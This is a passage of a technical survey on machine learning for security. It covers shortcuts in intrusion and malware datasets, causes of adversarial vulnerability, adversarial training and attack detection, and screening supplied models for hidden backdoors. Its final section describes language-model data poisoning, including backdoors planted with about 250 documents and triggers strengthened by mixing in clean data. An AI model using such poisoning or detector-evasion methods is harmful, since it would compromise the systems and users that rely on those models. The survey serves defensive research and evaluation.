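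Jacobs and colleagues confirmed the problem on real traffic. They recorded about 12 hours of it on a university campus and labelled it with Suricata, a conventional intrusion detector. nPrintML recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts and 14% of the 1,366 port scans. It had learned to identify a port scan by the absence of a second packet, but most of the scanners on the campus network sent one. Suricata's labels are imperfect, but errors in them could hardly explain why nPrintML recognised no denial-of-service attempts.

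*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, covers nine published models, all with F1 scores close to 1. It concludes that none can be trusted outside its original data, and traces every failure to how the training data was collected, generated or represented. Willinger and colleagues chose the models informally from the few papers they could reproduce, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. They also had no sound model to try Trustee on, so the paper does not show how often it would raise suspicions about one.

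### How common the faults are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem in 90% of them. Shortcuts were clearly present in 20%, which is probably an underestimate because the study's reviewers often could not tell whether a model relied on shortcuts if the paper included no attempt to explain the model's decisions.

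One of their experiments tested Android malware detection. In a large public collection, most harmless apps come from the Google Play store, while much of the malware comes from Chinese app markets. With that mix, a detector using the features of the established DREBIN system caught 96.4% of malicious apps. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the web address play.google.com, so the detector was partly recognising the app store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because just one app in 11 was malicious.

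Explanations were less conclusive for VulDeePecker, a neural network that finds vulnerable code. Arp and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation and found high scores for brackets, commas and the placeholders that stand for numbers. They had noticed that some buffer sizes occur almost only in the safe examples, and concluded that the network relied on such patterns. But the placeholders hide the actual sizes from the network, which weakens that part of the argument. A comparison with a linear model that looks only at short runs of adjacent symbols is more convincing. At the same false-alarm rate, the linear model caught 96.3% of vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%, so the dataset evidently did not require a model to follow the logic of a program.

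Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined more than 65 attacks in seven widely cited intrusion datasets and found questionable design in all seven, including wrong labels, attacks on closed ports and millions of nearly identical connections. In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack targets the same web page, so 97% of the server's replies to these attacks are within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No harmless connection has a reply of that size. LUCID, a neural network with 100 inputs, scored an F1 of 0.997 on this traffic. Flood and colleagues got the same score from a random forest with three inputs.

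In another of the datasets, UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time to live are enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues fooled every model they tried by changing only the features related to these two, so shortcuts can make a model easier to attack as well as less reliable in ordinary use. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used both datasets to test explanation methods. An explanation of a model trained on such data can be completely faithful to the model without helping anyone understand real attacks.

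### Encrypted traffic in 2026

The detectors above are several years old. Newer traffic classifiers train first on large amounts of unlabelled raw traffic, much as language models train on text, and then on a smaller labelled set. They mostly work on encrypted traffic, where the content is unreadable and much of the evidence comes from the packet headers, which also contain most of the known shortcuts.

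Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, search for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model. Their tool, BiasSeeker, extracts every field from every packet and measures how much each field reveals about the label. The measure is adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E)

I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. E is the value of I expected if the labels were shuffled at random. H(X) and H(Y) are the uncertainty in X and Y. Subtracting E corrects for fields with many values, which can have high mutual information with the label by chance. Suppose 1,000 packets, half of them malicious, each have a unique serial number. The number identifies the packet and therefore its label, so I is 1 bit, the maximum. I would also be 1 bit with shuffled labels, so E is 1 bit and the AMI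 is zero. A field that matches the label exactly, such as a time to live of 64 for every malicious packet and 128 for every other packet, scores close to 1.

An expert then sorts the highest-scoring fields into three types. Identifiers, such as addresses, ports and the server name, can reveal the label directly. Counters, such as timestamps and sequence numbers, start at a value that depends on the machine or session, so packets recorded together have similar values. The remaining fields, such as the time to live, the checksum and the window size (how much data a computer is ready to receive), depend mainly on network conditions or have little to do with the task. To test whether the window size depends on network conditions, Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one. The divergence between the two window size distributions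 was 2.36 on a standard measure, compared with 0.06 for the length of the TCP data.

Across 19 public datasets, addresses and ports were consistently among the fields most strongly linked to the label. Hardware addresses were also strongly linked to it in malware datasets, as were sequence numbers and timestamps in datasets of encrypted apps. Wang and colleagues then disguised the suspect fields in six datasets and measured accuracy again, apparently after retraining. The table shows the results for NetMamba, one of the newer classifiers.

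| Dataset | All fields | Random addresses and ports | Random starting sequence numbers | Random time to live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5% | 78.2% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 90.5% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
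| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 25.5% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, by between 0.7 and 13.6 percentage points. The other changes had less consistent effects, and some raised accuracy slightly. On SurfsharkVPN, disguising the sequence numbers lowered NetMamba's accuracy by almost 11 points, but a decision tree's accuracy fell by only about one point, from 96.6% to 95.5%. The remaining fields evidently contained enough information to identify the apps, and the tree used it better than NetMamba did.

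Each of these results used training and test records from the same dataset. The accuracies therefore show how well a model can still predict without a suspect field, but not whether it has become more reliable. If accuracy stays at 98%, the model may have learned a real pattern, or it may now rely on another quirk of the recording. Only a test on traffic recorded elsewhere could distinguish the two.

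BiasSeeker can also miss shortcuts because it scores each field separately. Suppose that two header bits are equal in all malicious packets and different in all harmless ones, and that each bit is 1 half of the time in both groups. Each bit alone has an AMI of zero, but together they determine the label, and a neural network could easily learn the combination. Wang and colleagues argue that a shortcut must appear among the top fields because it has to be related to the label, but in this example only the combination of bits is related to the label. The method also doesn't show which fields a particular model uses. It is best used as a quick first pass that reduces hundreds of fields to a short list before a developer explains the trained model.

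Wang and colleagues don't recommend deleting every suspect field. The server name is a sensible way to identify an app but a fragile way to detect malware, because malware writers can change it. A fixed address may be useful in a factory where the machines never move. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends partly on where the organisation will use the model.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these successes depended on an expert recognising a strange feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that relying on an expert in this way often fails, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using medical images and photographs of dogs, they trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background by adding one of these marks to training images of a single class.

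To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took unmarked images that the model had put in other classes and added the mark. The model's score was the fraction of these images that switched to the marked class. They counted models scoring above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut, and used models scoring below 0.10 for all three marks as a normal comparison group.

Feature attribution could find the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues knew which mark to look for and explained images that contained it. It was less effective for the blur, which has no distinct shape for a saliency map to highlight. When they explained only images without the mark, no method could reliably distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones, because a shortcut, much like an accidental backdoor, can't contribute to the decision about an image that doesn't contain it. Feature attribution also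 produced false alarms, indicating that a model depended on a mark when it did not.

In a second experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among people who had been warned, only one method helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it can't help someone who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut.

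These results are less discouraging for tables of network traffic than for imagery. The shortcuts in the intrusion datasets affected most of the records in a class, so anyone who examined explanations of the model's output for a few hundred attacks would find them. A table also names each feature, and a network engineer can recognise "time to live" as suspicious more easily than an image analyst can spot a slight blur in drone video. But researchers can only publish the shortcuts they find, and nobody knows how many they have missed. A rare shortcut, such as a setting that only one attack tool uses, could go unnoticed in traffic data as well.

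*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues by proposing a different way to score post hoc explanation methods on unknown shortcuts, and argues that some can be effective. This approach still requires comparing models with and without the shortcut. A researcher can train both, but a buyer with one finished model usually can't.

### Looking without a suspect

Testing at another site is the most useful safeguard because the developer doesn't need to suspect a shortcut beforehand. If a detector does much worse on a second network, the developer can explain the same kinds of decision on both networks and look for features whose contributions have changed. The campus test of nPrintML similarly led Jacobs and colleagues to wonder why the model had recognised any port scans at all. They looked at its tree again and found the rule about the absent second packet.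 The second site has to be independent, however, because two datasets from the same laboratory may share machines, attack tools and recording software, and so contain the same shortcut.

Comparing a large neural network with a much simpler model can also give an early warning of shortcuts. If a model with three inputs does as well as the network, either the task is easy or the data contains a giveaway. A developer can make this comparison in an afternoon. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), an updated version of their study, Arp, Quiring and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from 13 small neural networks, with a simple rule. The rule raises an alarm whenever the number of packets in ten seconds is unusual. The two had similar ROC-AUCs on a recording of the Mirai botnet, malware that takes over household devices. In that recording, all harmless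 activity seems to stop as soon as the attack starts.

A planted shortcut can test a team of analysts as well as an explanation method. For example, one person gives most of the port scans in the training data an unusual window size and trains a model. The analysts then examine the model without knowing what the mark is, or whether there is one. Including some clean models would show how often the analysts raise a false alarm. A team that misses an obvious mark has little reason to trust its own finding that a real model is clean. The switching score can also be used to test suspected shortcuts in real models. If changing the time-to-live field on 1,000 harmless connections makes the detector call 700 of them attacks, the detector depends on that field, even if the field's attribution scores are low.

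### What a correction achieves

Removing a shortcut from the training data sometimes works well. Arp and colleagues tested two systems that identify programmers from their coding style, using entries to a programming competition. Competitors often paste in a personal template, most of which they never use. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy dropped by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. Arp and colleagues found that the retrained systems used features that allow more reliable identification. The 48% drop somewhat overstates how much the original systems relied on templates, because those systems had never seen files without them. The test files still came from the same competition, so the result doesn't show how well the systems would do on ordinary software.

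nPrintML is the opposite case. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live bits and retrained the model, then removed the next prominent features and retrained it again. They continued until only the TCP options remained, which are optional settings in the packet header. The F1 score was still 0.990, and the new trees still separated the traffic using single bits. When all the attacks in a recording come from a few machines, almost any trait of those machines will identify an attack. Deleting one trait leaves the others for the model to find. The factory detectors did something similar when they switched from exact port numbers to categories of port.

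Stable accuracy after deleting a feature is ambiguous. Jacobs and colleagues treat it as a strong sign of further shortcuts, but real attacks leave several kinds of evidence, and a good detector should still work without one of them. To tell the two apart, the developer has to explain the retrained model and ask the expert about the features it now relies on most. Deletion can also remove useful information. Timestamps show the delay between packets as well as when the recording took place, so replacing each one with the time since the previous packet, as Wang and colleagues did in one test, is better than deleting it.

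If shortcuts keep reappearing, the remedy is new data. For CIC-IDS-2017, that would mean sending harmless traffic from the attackers' machines and launching attacks from several operating systems inside and outside the network, so that the time to live no longer predicts the label. Willinger and colleagues describe a similar training process, which uses the faults that Trustee reveals to decide which data to collect next, then retrains the model and checks it again. Each round needs a fresh test site, or at least one that has not influenced the corrections. Otherwise the developer may choose changes that happen to suit that site, and the final score will be too high.

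## Using interpretability to understand and reduce weakness to adversarial inputs

A detector that relies on no shortcuts can still fail when an attacker chooses its inputs. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker looks for the worst case instead. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore write the goal of robust training as finding the weights θ that minimise

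average over (x, y) of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with δ in Δ(x)

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, and the maximum selects the most damaging change, δ.

An invented two-feature classifier shows how small changes add up. It scores aerial images from two brightness measurements, and a positive score means "tank":

score = 3x₁ − 4x₂

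An image with x₁ = 0.70 and x₂ = 0.45 scores 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly detects the tank. Suppose an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.05. Lowering x₁ by this amount reduces the score by 0.15, and raising x₂ reduces it by 0.20. Neither change is enough alone, but together they bring the score to −0.05, and the classifier misses the tank. On a standard measure of loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss rises from 0.55 for the original image to 0.72 in this worst case.

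If each input can change by at most ε, the score can drop by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale, the worst change lowers the score by 9.6. Random noise of the same size typically changes it by only about 0.17, because most of the effects cancel out. Tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor measure of a model's robustness to adversarial inputs.

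### What the attacker may change

For images, researchers usually limit the change to each pixel so that a person would not notice it. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255 of the pixel's range. This kind of limit suits an attacker who controls the image file. Someone painting a real vehicle can make obvious changes, but the paint has to fool the network from many angles and in changing light.

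A malicious program must still work after it is changed, so the attacker can't delete the code it needs. But the attacker can add a great deal to the file, because nobody compares it with an earlier version. Suppose x₁ in the example measured code essential to the attack, and x₂ measured text typical of harmless software. The attacker can't lower x₁ but can raise x₂ by 0.1, which lowers the score to −0.1. A test that allowed changes of only 0.05 in either direction would have missed this. A robustness figure applies only to the set of changes tested, so a figure measured on images is almost no use for judging a malware detector.

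### Fragile features in the data

Researchers disagree about why small changes have such large effects. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models learn patterns that are predictive but fragile. They call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, where x is the input and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.02 on every tank and −0.02 on every car. The texture is useful because it separates tanks from cars perfectly, but it is not robust to an attacker who can shift it by 0.05, since that turns every +0.02 into −0.03 and every −0.02 into +0.03.

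Unlike a shortcut, a fragile feature may work well on ordinary data from any source and fail only when somebody tampers with the input. Some features have both faults.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a dataset with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat. It still looks like a dog to a person.
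3. Label it "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network would do no better than guessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the new network reached 62.0% accuracy with random false labels. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features, and attributed to these traces at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the original random-label experiment. A second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. It always replaces a label with the next class in the list, so a network that relied on the visible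 content of each image would learn the wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues still got 33.4% accuracy with this version, compared with 10% for guessing.

Another experiment tried to remove the fragile features. The researchers altered images until they produced the same internal activations in a robust network as the original photographs did, then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. They also repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives Crawford and colleagues' results. The columns with a limit show robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

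| Training | Unaltered images | Limit 3/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (described below) | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Changing the data alone raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% at the smallest limit, but the gain vanished at 8/255. The improvement is good evidence that the data are part of the cause. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using fragile features, apparently because robust features are partly made up of fragile ones. Cleaning the training data once therefore does not replace robust training.

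### Blind spots in one model

Some adversarial examples don't seem to involve features of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit quirks of a single classifier. To estimate how common these are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the network under attack only in their random starting weights. An altered image that hardly changes the other four networks' output probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network, while one that fools them too probably uses a pattern they all learned from the data.

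Against an ordinary network, 64% of the successful attacks at a limit of 1/255 left the other networks' output almost unchanged, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Attacks that exploit blind spots seem to need smaller changes, while attacks use fragile features when the limit allows it. There is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds. The method also assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same patterns, and the experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

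### Many features in the same neurons

A more recent account looks for the cause inside the network. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each internal feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and when there are more features than neurons, some patterns must overlap. The value that the network reads for feature j is then

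aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's own activation, the v's are the patterns, and the sum runs over all the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target. This is the arithmetic of the two-feature classifier again, but inside the network.

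*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability rose with superposition in very small networks, but did not firmly extend the result to real ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Superposition can't be measured directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard network. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions had less superposition.

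Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small network using only the overlaps between its features. Attacks found by following the gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the network had enough units to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Feature overlap also helps explain why an attack on one model often works on another. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks that had arranged their features differently, but 98% did when strong correlations in the data had made the networks arrange their features in the same way.

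Results for photographs are weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues forced an image network to represent ten classes with two units, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten units the correlation was 0.16. Overlap in earlier layers may matter too, but the main tests covered only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

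*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) presents the main evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Instead, adversarial training reduced the number of internal features by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but increased it up to twofold on two-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in later layers. Gorton and Lewis studied the same kind of network and saw a reduction, but they used different images and inferred superposition from reconstruction error instead of counting features. Both measures also depend on the quality of the sparse autoencoder.

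### What would separate the accounts

The two main accounts disagree about the cause of the weakness. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the data, so any accurate model trained in the ordinary way should have it. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its pattern overlaps with the patterns used to determine the class.

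The decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a network without changing its size or training data, then measure its accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. If accuracy on adversarial inputs rose while the network kept using the same patterns in the images, that would show that overlap had caused the weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that nobody has settled whether this is possible. The most controlled tests so far reduced overlap by widening the network, which also gave it more capacity.

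In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to combine the accounts. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for fragile features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer features to represent. However, the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the attacks were scaled to the size of the whole input, so an attack could shift the input by roughly 1, while no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2. Any training against such attacks would probably discard the weak features, so the result is better evidence that the explanation is consistent than that it holds for real networks.

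In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe the problem geometrically. They started from random noise, changed it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about ten. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore fills nearly all of the space, and almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have images that varied in fewer directions, although the number was still about 250 for the most robust network. This describes vulnerable networks but doesn't explain why training produces them, and it is compatible with either of the other accounts.

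Fragile features are currently the best-supported explanation for adversarial weakness in real image networks, because the relabelling experiment works on photographs. The causal evidence for superposition comes almost entirely from toy models. Blind spots also exist, so there is unlikely to be a single explanation.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the formula at the start of this section. For each batch of training examples, the computer alters the inputs in several small steps, following the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs and keeping the total change within the limit. It then updates the weights so that the model classifies the altered examples correctly. With ten steps per batch, this takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training.

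For the two-feature classifier, this amounts to training on the score minus 0.05 × (3 + 4) for every tank. The model keeps weight on a feature only if it separates the classes by more than the attacker can shift it. The faint texture does not, so the model stops using it and loses whatever accuracy it provided. In Crawford and colleagues' table, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.3 percentage points and raised it by about 61 points under attacks limited to 8/255. At twice that limit, most of the protection was gone.

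Making a model robust may reduce its accuracy less than it appears to, since fragile features can also cause errors when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones.

Sharpness-aware minimisation takes less computation and trains the model to tolerate small changes to its weights instead of its inputs. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% for perturbations of 1/255, but accuracy at 5/255 was 0.7% with or without it, so it seems to protect mainly against blind spots.

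Adversarial training of a malware classifier needs a program that alters files so that they still run, or at least one that changes only the features an attacker could change. Training against small changes to every feature would use the model's capacity on files that can't exist and leave it vulnerable to attackers who add a lot of content to a file.

### Robust models are easier to read

The gradient of an ordinary image network usually looks like noise. Several research groups cited by Stevinson and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow meaningful parts of the image, such as the outline of an object. One would expect this if adversarial training removed the model's sensitivity to faint patterns and left only its sensitivity to larger ones.

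The improvement is uneven, and a moderately robust network can still be mostly uninterpretable. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the images that networks generated from noise for each of ten classes. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, people could recognise none of the classes. At 60% they could recognise a dog and a horse, and at 71% also a deer.

These findings also affect how analysts should judge a saliency map. If a network relies on fragile patterns, a noisy map may be faithful, and smoothing it into a neat outline hides what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues make this point and conclude that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the training also changes.

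### Readable models are not necessarily robust

Readability alone does not make a model robust. The two-feature classifier at the start of this section is completely readable, yet a change of 0.05 defeats it. DeepWeave's bot rule has the same weakness, because an attacker can avoid it by switching ports.

Bereska and colleagues cite several studies in which techniques meant to improve interpretability also made networks more robust. But some of these techniques penalise large gradients, which directly limits how far a small change to the input can move the score, so the robustness may come from the penalty rather than the readability. Feature counts also rise in some adversarially trained networks, which suggests that robust models are not readable simply because they contain fewer features.

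Interpretability helps more reliably by showing developers which weaknesses to fix. A developer can list the features that contribute most to "harmless" verdicts and identify those an attacker could add at will. In the malware version of the example, that feature is x₂, the text typical of harmless software. If the developer forbids negative weights on such features, adding that text can never lower the score. However, the classifier will raise more false alarms, because it can no longer count the text as evidence that a file is harmless.

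### Flagging altered inputs

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered inputs. Feature attributions are a weak basis for this. In the two-feature example, measured from a reference of zero, the contributions are 2.1 and −1.8 before the attack and 1.95 and −2.0 after it. Each changes by about 11% or less, which is enough to change the answer. With thousands of features, each contribution could change even less. Attackers can also manipulate some explanations directly. Attributions are more useful after an attack, when an analyst knows that the detector missed a file and wants to find out why.

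Internal activations look more promising. Gorton and Lewis counted the active sparse-autoencoder features in ResNet18 for 100,000 images. In the last of the network's four stages, unaltered images activated 126 features on average. An attack that takes many small steps raised the average to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis did not test the count as a detector, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how well it would work, assuming the counts follow a bell curve. In the last stage, the ROC-AUC would be close to 1.0 for the many-step attack and about 0.53, barely better than guessing, for the one-step attack. In the first stage, it would be about 0.92 for both. A first-stage threshold that caught 90% of either attack would also flag roughly one in six unaltered images, far too many for a drone feed in which attacks are rare.

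Crawford and colleagues' results point to a similar gap. When they randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured images that exploited blind spots, about 86% returned to their correct label, but 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept their false label. Comparing a model's answers before and after such changes could therefore expose attacks that exploit blind spots but miss nearly all ordinary ones.

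### Testing against an informed attacker

None of these attacks tried to avoid detection. A real attacker may learn how the detector works, from a publication, a leaked file or many trial queries, and then look for inputs that fool both the model and the detector. An extra condition does not necessarily make an attack much harder. When Crawford and colleagues required their attack to leave other networks' answers correct, it still fooled the target 98.1% of the time at a limit of 16/255.

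A defence therefore needs to be tested against attackers who know about it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 altered images fool a model, and a detector flags 380 of those 400. The other 20 get through, so the attack success rate is 2%. If testers who know the detector then get 300 of 1,000 altered images past both the model and the detector, the rate to report is 30%. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university research teams, asks for defences to be tested against adversaries who adapt, and for common measures of performance under such attacks. DARPA's earlier GARD programme also worked on defences against deceptive inputs.

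A credible test has several other requirements:

- The testers have the model's weights, the detector and its alarm threshold.
- They make only changes that a real attacker could make, and check that altered programs still run.
- They report false alarms on unaltered inputs alongside the attack success rate.
- They keep raising the limit until accuracy collapses.

The last requirement is to test the attack itself. Some defences flatten the gradient, which makes attacks that follow it fail without making the model more robust. If accuracy stays high however large the allowed change is, the attack has probably failed for this reason. The accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell as expected, from 61.6% at a maximum change of 8/255 to 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255.

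Salvatore and colleagues note that even a good test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) warns that attacks and defences do not by themselves provide clear evidence for certification. Verification can provide that evidence by proving that no change in Δ(x) alters the model's answer for a given input. At the time of the survey, verification worked only for small networks or gave approximate bounds. The factory intrusion detector, with 426 weights and offsets, is small enough for an exact proof, although somebody would still have to specify correctly what an intruder can change.

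## Screening a supplied model for hidden triggers

An attacker who can tamper with a model before delivery can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. *TrojAI*, a programme page from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A backdoor could make it label anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian, and an ordinary acceptance test would probably not detect this.

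Screening has to start from the finished model because the buyer usually has little else. The supplier may refuse to share the training data, or may have started from a public model that a stranger had already fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to add a backdoor. IARPA warns that such a backdoor may survive retraining for another task.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

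Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, and the number needed for fine-tuning was also nearly constant. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks. Applying the result to today's leading models, which are much larger, is an extrapolation, but nothing in the trend suggests that their size protects them.

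In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the researchers used lists of numbers to link a trigger to answers in German. A model fine-tuned only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. Mixing in clean lists without the trigger created the backdoor, and adding more of them made it stronger. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was greatest at intermediate proportions of poisoned data. The researchers' explanation is that a model associates German with the task if every example contains the trigger, and that clean examples of the same task lead it to associate German with the trigger instead.

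A developer who tests suspicious data by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the data is harmless. Mixing in trusted examples of the same kind could then make the problem worse. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### The TrojAI tests

IARPA's TrojAI programme is the largest public test of methods for finding backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes more than two dozen rounds held between 2020 and 2024. The test teams, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

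In a typical round, research teams received a set of models labelled "clean" or "backdoored" and built a detector. They submitted it as sealed software, which NIST ran on models the teams never saw. As it would for a buyer, the detector had to work on an unfamiliar model without human help. But the teams' task was easier than a buyer's, because the unfamiliar models were made by the same process as the labelled ones.

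### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights without running the model. The simplest trace is in the last layer. If a trigger sends every image to one class, the last layer has to map a much wider range of internal patterns to that class than to the others. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that the weights leading to the target class are then larger on average. Dixon's Q can test for this by dividing the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose the weights for five classes add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.1. Q is (3.1 − 1.3) / (3.1 − 1.0), or 0.86, so the fifth class is worth investigating as a possible target. A trigger that affects only one source class may not leave this trace.

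Other methods learn what to look for. The International Computer Science Institute calculated many statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and trained a tree-based classifier on the results for known clean and backdoored models. Another TrojAI method uses the weights directly:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, ideally the clean public model from which the supplier started.
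2. Rescale each block of weights so that blocks with large values do not dominate.
3. If the models started from different random weights, sort the weights within each block by value.
4. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models, and the 1,000 best individual weights within them.
5. Fit a linear classifier to these weights.

The classifier gives the probability of a backdoor as

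p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b))

where T is the list of selected weights from the suspect model, and w and b are the classifier's own weights and offset.

Sorting is necessary because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. For example, one network might have three units with weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, and another might have the same units in the order 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. If the connections to the next layer are reordered to match, the two networks give identical outputs, but a classifier that compares them position by position finds large differences. After sorting, both lists are −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9.

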